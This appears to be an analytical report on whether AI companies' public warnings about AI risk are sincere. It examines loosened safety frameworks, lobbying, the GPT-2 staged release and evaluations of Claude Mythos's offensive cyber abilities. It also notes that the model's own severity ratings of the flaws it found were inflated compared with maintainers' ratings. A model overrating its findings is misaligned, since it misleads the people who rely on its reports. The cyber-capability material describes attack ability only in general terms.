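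An unexpected consequence reveals little about belief, however. Someone arrested for a speech may have made it to get attention and expected applause. How the company behaved once it knew the consequences matters more. Anthropic's leaders called in September for a slowdown, and its head of alignment science said publicly that AI could kill humanity, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the company warns only when warning is profitable. The case is also weaker because the government might have restricted Anthropic's models even if the company had said little about their risks. OpenAI also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, and it had used risk words about an eighth as often as Anthropic.

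### Loosened promises

The evidence on the other side begins with safety frameworks, in which companies promise to test their models and say what they will do if the results are bad. If companies believe the danger is growing, outsiders might expect these promises to get stricter.

In *Silent Revision*, Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute collected the frameworks of twelve developers and examined the revisions made by the seven that had published more than one version. He broke each document into separate commitments, traced 710 of them from one version to the next, and judged whether each important change strengthened or weakened the commitment. He then checked whether the company's own account of the revision disclosed the change.

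Of 306 important changes to existing commitments, 230, or 75 per cent, weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments. Under Zhu's strict standard, a company was silent about a change unless an account identified the change and its direction. By that standard, companies were silent about 64 per cent of changes, including 70 per cent of the weakenings and 52 per cent of the strengthenings. Under a lenient standard, which required only a mention of the relevant class of commitment, they were silent about 30 per cent of changes.

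| Revision | Commitments weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, first version to version 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |

In version 3.0, Anthropic loosened its promises to act alone. It explained at length why it made this change, which was the most controversial one, but did not mention that it had also dropped a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. OpenAI replaced its commitment to keep allowing outside research and government access with a narrower clause on outside testing that it can use at its discretion. It did not include this among the twelve items in its list of changes.

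Zhu says that silence is not evidence of concealment, and that the people who write the lists may just be proud of the new parts. Anthropic also publishes marked-up copies showing every change for five of its seven revisions, though not for the largest, and no other developer publishes such copies. One weakness of the coding is that Anthropic's Claude models did both the first pass and the checks, and no human coder worked independently of Zhu. The researchers who used Claude to code incidents and filings had at least one person check a sample.

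When a company weakens a safety promise, that is ambiguous evidence about whether it believes its own warnings. In its policy, Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the second group that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A company might write this because it thinks AI is dangerous and that a rival would build it less carefully, or because it wants credit for a promise without having to keep it. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, takes the second view and says the company is dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself.

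The conditional promises make one version of the accusation harder to reject. A company that accompanies its warnings with a public offer to slow down if every rival agrees gives up almost nothing unless they all do. Marcus said much the same about the June proposal.

### What they asked lawmakers for

Lobbying documents are better evidence than essays of what a company wants. In June 2023 TIME published a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in September 2022, while they were drafting the EU's AI Act. In it, OpenAI argued that officials should not treat general-purpose systems such as its GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate hearing that the government should license powerful models. That month he also said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the new law, but he soon took that back.

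These positions are compatible if Altman thought that GPT-3 was fairly harmless and that its successors might not be. They also fit the distraction explanation, which predicts that a company will warn about future catastrophe and resist rules on its current products. An objection like ExxonMobil's also applies, because OpenAI wrote the lobbying paper eight months before his testimony and before it released ChatGPT.

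In October 2026, the press obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes an explanation from Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs. He says the draft put Anthropic's published proposals into legal language and left out newer ideas, such as Amodei's on slowing the pace of development. Mowshowitz thinks companies circulate bills to say what they are asking for, and that offering this one as late as September was a bad sign. In his essay, Amodei asked the public to support a slowdown, but the company's lobbyists had not yet turned that request into a clause. Later drafts can confirm or undermine Cimino's explanation that the ideas were too new.

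### The statement of 18 November

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it.

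About 430 people had signed by the following evening, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026). They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and several Fields Medal winners in mathematics. *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) points out that safety researchers signed alongside people who want AI built as fast as possible. Marcus and Giansiracusa, two critics from the June dispute, also signed.

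David Krueger is also a signatory, although he told Canadian parliamentarians that the story of a corporate publicity stunt was demonstrably false. The two positions are consistent, because the statement takes the danger seriously and objects to Anthropic's response to it, rather than accusing the company of making it up. In 2023, the organisation behind the statement had collected Amodei's signature for its one-sentence warning about extinction.

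The list of signatories adds less evidence than its length suggests. A mathematician has no special knowledge of why Anthropic published an essay on a given day, and a few signatories run or have invested in competing AI businesses. The organisers also picked their date. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presents the statement as a challenge ahead of the share offering, when press attention would be highest. Most people would accept that the organisers could choose the date for effect and still believe every word, and Anthropic deserves the same allowance.

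The specific charges deserve more weight than the signatures because readers can check them. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and by Mowshowitz's reading it presents self-improving AI to investors as central to its business. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), the company answers that it wants to make safety something companies compete on and that it remains true to its founding vision. Nolan also quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who says many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. If Anthropic built its reputation for caution to win over people who worry about AI, the strategy was failing with some of them by the time the company sold its shares.

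### When a warning helps a rival

Anthropic told METR that it removed evidence to avoid helping its competitors. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), by Haotian Ding, an economist at Renmin University of China, models this concern mathematically. In the paper, a laboratory has found verifiable proof of a dangerous ability in its own AI system. If the laboratory publishes the proof, other people can protect themselves, for instance by fixing software. But its rival also gets evidence that the laboratory is advanced, because advanced laboratories find dangerous abilities more often than less advanced ones. The rival may conclude that it is falling behind and speed up.

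In Ding's worked example, 70 per cent of the laboratories that find such a danger are advanced. Speeding up is worth 10 to the rival if the sender is advanced and nothing if it isn't, and it costs 6 once a danger has been confirmed. The rival therefore speeds up only if it thinks there is at least a 60 per cent chance that the sender is advanced. If the rival speeds up, an advanced sender loses 3 and a less advanced one loses 1, because an advanced sender has more to lose from being chased. The cost of preparing a warning varies between 0 and 12.

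Suppose a warning is worth 4 to the laboratory that publishes it. If the rival never sped up in response, any laboratory with a cost below 4 would publish, and 70 per cent of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, so the rival ought to speed up. If the rival always sped up, an advanced laboratory would publish only when its cost was below 1, and a less advanced one only when its cost was below 3. Only 44 per cent of warnings would then come from advanced laboratories, so the rival ought to ignore them. In the only stable outcome, the rival speeds up after about 61 per cent of warnings.

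Advanced laboratories then publish 18 per cent of their dangerous findings, and the others publish 28 per cent. A sensible reader who sees a warning should therefore lower the chance that the sender is advanced from 70 to 60 per cent. The most advanced companies have the most reason to keep quiet, which weakens the idea that a warning is a good way to show off, at least when it reveals nothing else about the model.

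In the model, the sender of a warning gains from avoiding an accident that would also hurt it, a benefit worth 0.75 in the example, and from any outside reward, such as a government subsidy or good publicity. Raising the reward gives the following results.

| Total value of a warning to the sender | Advanced laboratories that warn | Others that warn | Chance that the sender is advanced | Chance that the rival speeds up | Change in the chance of an accident, in percentage points |
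|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (no outside reward) | 3% | 5% | 60% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 2.475 | 11% | 18% | 60% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 4 | 18% | 28% | 60% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 7 | 33% | 50% | 61% | 100% | +0.077 |

If a company gains nothing from a warning except a lower risk of disaster, the warning always makes an accident less likely. Preparing it takes resources and publishing it may provoke a rival, so the company publishes only if it expects the good to outweigh the harm. Anyone who knew that the company gained nothing else could take the warning as evidence that it believed publishing would reduce the danger.

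An outside reward invalidates that inference. A moderate reward leads laboratories to publish warnings they would otherwise have withheld, which makes the world safer. A large one leads them to publish even when the rival's reaction does more harm than the warning prevents. Readers would see more warnings, all of them true, and the chance that the sender was advanced would barely change, so they could not tell from the warnings alone that anything had changed.

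If critics are right that frightening statements please investors, then investors are supplying an outside reward for making them. Even true and sincere warnings would then no longer be evidence that the sender had weighed the consequences and found them good. This accusation is more careful than the one most critics make, but it depends on the size of a reward that nobody has yet measured.

The model covers one sender, one rival and one decision. It assumes that every warning comes with proof, so it cannot describe an essay about the future or a company that exaggerates. Ding also notes that if the leader were too far ahead to catch, a warning might discourage the rival instead. The model doesn't neatly fit the launch of Mythos either, because Anthropic published test results alongside its warning, which told competitors directly how good Mythos was. OpenAI expanded its programme giving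 selected users access to cybersecurity tools soon afterwards, but the programme had existed since February, and public records don't show that Anthropic prompted the expansion.

Ding's example also includes a private channel that lets a laboratory warn the people who need to protect themselves without telling its rival. If private reports are worth slightly less to the sender than public ones (3.75 against 4), advanced laboratories send about a third of their reports privately. The rival then speeds up after only 8 per cent of public warnings, down from 61 per cent, and accident risk falls by more than six times as much.

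Researchers who collect only public warnings would miss those private reports and every finding a company kept to itself. Ding suggests that a regulator or an independent evaluator keep a confidential log of all the companies' test results. If the log dated each dangerous finding, an investigator could see which findings a company published, which it withheld, and whether it delayed publication until a convenient time.

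## Checking past warnings against later events

Outsiders can compare a company's warnings with later events even without the kind of confidential log Ding proposes. If the dangers repeatedly turn out smaller than the company said, it has exaggerated, whatever its reasons.

Whether a warning proved accurate is much weaker evidence of whether it was sincere. Altman's forecast about jobs may have been an honest mistake, and in Ding's model a laboratory may publish a warning partly for an outside reward even though every warning is true.

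### How to score a warning

The investigator starts by writing down the claim in one sentence, keeping the speaker's hedges. She adds the date and any deadline, conditions or probability the speaker gave. Many warnings contain several claims, which need separate scores. For example, "Our model can break into computers, and criminals could do enormous damage with one like it" contains one claim about a model, which testers can check within weeks, and another about the world, which may take years to check.

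She then decides what evidence would confirm or refute each claim, before looking at any of it. The evidence should come from people the company neither pays nor controls. She may already know how old warnings turned out, so it is safer to write one rule for each kind of claim and apply it to every company.

Some warnings will be too vague to score, and a researcher should count those too. If a company has issued 20 warnings, only three can be scored, and two of those came true, "two out of three" is a misleading summary of its record.

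The usual measure of a probability forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If we treat Jack Clark's forecast of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 as exactly 60 per cent, he will score (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if it happens and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 every time. Averaging scores over dozens of forecasts shows who does better than that, but AI executives have published few forecasts with numbers.

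Warnings of extinction can't be scored fairly, because no one would be alive to record that one had come true. People can only record them as wrong or not yet due.

A warning that prevents harm also looks like a false alarm. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing computers that might have failed on 1 January 2000, and few problems occurred. Some people concluded that the danger had been a hoax, and others that the repairs had worked. Countries such as Italy and South Korea had done much less and also had few failures, which suggests that at least some of the alarm was excessive. Investigators of AI warnings should look for similar comparisons between places that acted on a warning and places that did not.

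### The ExxonMobil projections

Climate projections are much easier to score. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) compared the temperature projections that ExxonMobil's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with the warming that followed. Depending on the test, 63 to 83 per cent of the projections were accurate. The projections averaged 0.20 ± 0.04 °C of warming per decade.

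The researchers also calculated a skill score, on which 100 per cent is a perfect match and 0 is no better than assuming no warming. ExxonMobil's projections averaged 72 per cent. The projections that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 per cent.

Part of the difference between 63 and 83 per cent comes from how the tests treat conditions such as carbon dioxide emissions. A scientist may understand the climate well and still guess future emissions wrongly. One test compared temperatures over time. The other compared the warming with the change in the heat trapped by the atmosphere, which largely removes the error caused by a wrong guess.

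AI warnings are rarely as easy to check as the ExxonMobil scientists' forecasts of global warming. Those forecasts gave numbers, and several independent groups measure the world's temperature. Emissions also continued, so the condition for warming was met. An AI company usually says that something "could" happen, owns the model that outsiders would need to test, and may change the outcome by warning people or withholding the model. The tests also go out of date within months as models improve.

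The accuracy of ExxonMobil's climate projections was evidence about the company's honesty only because its advertisements cast doubt on what its scientists had projected. There is no such contradiction when an AI company publishes an accurate warning, so the warning's accuracy alone doesn't show whether the company was honest.

### GPT-2, 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI described a language model that could continue any piece of text, and declined to release the full version. *Better language models and their implications*, the company's announcement, warned that people might use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

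| Claim in February 2019 | Evidence that could check it | Score at full release, November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Models like GPT-2 could produce convincing false text | Surveys of readers | Confirmed, with a person choosing the samples |
| People could misuse the full model on a large scale | Misuse of the model or of a full-sized copy | Not confirmed after two months with a public copy |
| Withholding it would limit who copied it first and buy time | Copies by other groups | Partly confirmed |

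OpenAI did not oversell the text. It said it had picked the samples by hand, and that on familiar subjects the model wrote something reasonable about half the time. That August, OpenAI reported a Cornell University survey in which 72 per cent of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. A person had selected the GPT-2 articles for the survey, as a propagandist would before publishing them.

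*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, in which it published increasingly large versions of the model with time between them to study the risks. OpenAI released a small version in February, a larger one in May, one about half the full size in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

Others replicated GPT-2 despite the delay. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had done so, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model five times as large. Two other teams had also adopted staged release, but on 22 August the researchers Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published a full-sized copy of GPT-2 that anyone could download.

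When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no working code or actual cases, and it acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. This is some evidence of a false alarm, because anyone could have used Gokaslan and Cohen's copy for more than two months by then. But two months is little time for misuse to happen and be discovered, so the finding doesn't settle what people would do with a full-sized model.

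The reasons for the release are more awkward for the company. Readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, hardly more than the 6.72 for the version released in August, so releasing it seemed to add little danger. Yet researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and its output was still hard to detect. In August OpenAI had estimated that a useful detector would need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate, but in November its own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text. If such a detector also wrongly flagged 5 per cent of human writing, it would flag 50,000 of every million genuine posts.

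The arguments about motive had begun by the day after the announcement, when Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, listed academic researchers' objections, including that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention. Lowe (2019), who disclosed that he had been an intern at OpenAI, wrote in *OpenAI’s GPT-2* that the episode held an important lesson about handling research that people might misuse. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient, defended the decision because researchers have to consider the effects of what they release.

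Later in the year Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for AI had also released a model in stages, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Clark defended the release as a precedent, saying that people who would one day handle far more powerful AI needed historical examples and that OpenAI was creating one. His defence doesn't depend on GPT-2 having been dangerous, so evidence on whether people later misused the model can't refute it.

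People later used language models for spam and propaganda. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had shut down several covert influence campaigns that used its models, though those models were much stronger than GPT-2 and the campaigns had attracted little attention. OpenAI was therefore right in 2019 about the kind of misuse to expect, but that doesn't show that withholding GPT-2 was necessary. If misuse of any later model can confirm a warning about an earlier one, the warning is impossible to refute.

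### Claude Mythos, 2026

Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026) that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company said that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting such flaws, that similar abilities would soon spread, and that the consequences could be severe. It restricted the model to eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their software first, and because Anthropic did not yet have safeguards to block the most dangerous uses. The same announcement gave the price that participants would pay once their free credits ran out.

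| Claim in April 2026 | Evidence that could check it | Score by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws | Outside reviewers and the software's maintainers | Largely confirmed, with severity overrated |
| It surpassed all but the most skilled people | Government tests | Partly confirmed, on poorly defended systems |
| Similar abilities would soon spread | Tests of rival models | Confirmed within weeks |
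| The consequences could be severe | Attacks that used such models | Not yet due |
| Anthropic would report publicly within 90 days | Publication of a report | Confirmed on day 45 |

The best independent evidence about Mythos's cyber abilities comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system.

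### Counting the flaws

In a 22 May update, Anthropic reported that Mythos had rated 6,202 of the flaws it found in open-source software as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6 per cent were real, but only 62.4 per cent were high or critical.

Anthropic engaged those firms, so the ratings of the people who maintain the software are more independent. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's ratings with the maintainers' in about September. Among findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. Maintainers might underrate flaws in their own work, and Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells information about vulnerabilities. The comparison is still a direct measurement of exaggeration,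 but the exaggeration came from the model's ratings and may not have been deliberate.

"Thousands" is probably still accurate after the correction. If 90.6 per cent of the 6,202 flaws were real and maintainers agreed that about half of those were serious, roughly 2,900 serious flaws would remain. This assumes the flaws people have checked are typical of the rest.

Repairs have been much slower. Coopersmith (2026) copied the company's figures for May to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, so they can be compared with those Anthropic (2026) gave in November.

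| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The November figures include flaws found by other Claude models, so they can't be credited to Mythos alone. A low share of patches doesn't show that the flaws weren't real. Anthropic said that some volunteer maintainers asked it to slow down because they could not keep up. Companies that fix their own code moved faster. According to Anthropic, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

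Garrity found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, while its detailed ledger showed only 202. He also doubted the high share of findings that the company counted as real, because it had withdrawn more ledger entries than maintainers had fixed. Part of the explanation may be that Anthropic counts a flaw as real even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer sees no need to fix it.

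The number of vulnerabilities credited to a model depends on how a vulnerability is defined, as the curl project's experience shows. Curl, a program for transferring data, runs in an estimated thirty billion installations. Mythos reported five vulnerabilities in it, and the curl team confirmed one. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), concluded that "the big hype around this model so far was primarily marketing", but noted that he had seen its work on only one program.

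In November an Anthropic scanning service, which may use a different model, sent Stenberg's team 45 more reports. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that five were vulnerabilities, all minor, and 36 were ordinary bugs. He judged the reports high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities", though his project had also tightened its definition of a vulnerability. A critic could call the 40 reports that weren't vulnerabilities false alarms, while a defender could point out that 41 of the 45 identified real problems.

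### Whether Mythos was special

Bruce Schneier, a prominent security expert, called the project "a fantastic PR move" in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release the details. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, called finding and exploiting flaws "hardly a new feat" for a language model and said rivals were closing any gap. The EFF was arguing against the June export restriction, so it had a reason to play down the difference.

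In April, results from the AI Security Institute (AISI) showed Mythos clearly ahead of the other models AISI had tested by then, at least in carrying out attacks. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 just 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 finished a simulated attack in three of ten attempts, the same as Mythos had at first. A newer version of Mythos finished it in six. If GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large in favour of Mythos about 18 per cent of the time.

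AISI had estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both models were well above that trend. They were therefore unusual compared with earlier models, but the gap between them did not last long.

A rival arrived quickly, which weakens any suggestion that Mythos was uniquely dangerous but confirms Anthropic's prediction that such abilities would soon spread. Critics can fairly ask how much a head start of a few weeks helped, given that maintainers had patched only 97 of the reported open-source flaws by late May. The Firefox repairs suggest that it helped organisations with their own security staff more.

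Anthropic's reason for the restriction needs a separate check. On 22 May it wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to release such models safely. Eighteen days later it launched Claude Fable 5, which EFF groups with Mythos. The company may have finished its safeguards in that time, or it may have overstated the obstacle in May. Outside tests of the safeguards as they stood in May and June would help show which.

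### The harm that has not arrived

Garrity (2026), in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, looked for signs that attackers were benefiting. Attackers had exploited one of the 126 published vulnerabilities that came from Anthropic's findings. They had exploited 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had found with the help of AI, or 1.3 per cent, which is about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. Roughly 200 vulnerabilities were attacked within a month of publication, as in the two previous years, but the typical time from publication to a known attack fell from 120 days to 80.

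These numbers are evidence against a sudden disaster in the first half of 2026, but they are a weak test of the warning. Anthropic reported the flaws it found to people who could fix them, so a successful warning would also lead to few attacks on those flaws. The warning was about attackers using a similar model to find flaws themselves, so the right measure is how many attacks used previously unknown flaws that attackers had found with AI, before and after models like Mythos became widely available. Investigators could also compare attacks on software that Anthropic's partners had scanned with attacks on similar software that nobody had scanned.

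### A forecast due in March 2028

OpenAI's plan of 8 June 2026 contains a forecast for March 2028. The company hedged the forecast with "may", but AFP's report in The Star stated it more strongly. The two versions need separate scores, and OpenAI should be judged only on its own wording.

| Version | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's: AI does a significant fraction of the research | An outside evaluator finds that AI chose, ran and interpreted at least a quarter of the company's experiments | AI mainly carries out experiments that people designed |
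| AFP's: AI designs its successor | An AI system makes the main design and training decisions for a new model that outperforms it | People still make those decisions, even if AI does most of the work |

The threshold of a quarter is arbitrary because OpenAI did not define "significant", but someone has to choose one before the results are in. Strictly, OpenAI's version cannot be refuted because the company wrote "may", so a failed prediction would show only that it had drawn attention to something that did not happen.

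The forecast has other weaknesses as a test of risk warnings. OpenAI treats automated research as a goal, according to AFP, so a correct forecast would partly show that the company had carried out its plan. OpenAI also controls the evidence, as Anthropic did when it removed material from METR's published assessment. If OpenAI is the only source in March 2028, the investigator should record the forecast as unverified.

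The share of code that AI writes should not count as evidence for either version, because in June 2026 Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code while people there were still deciding what to build.
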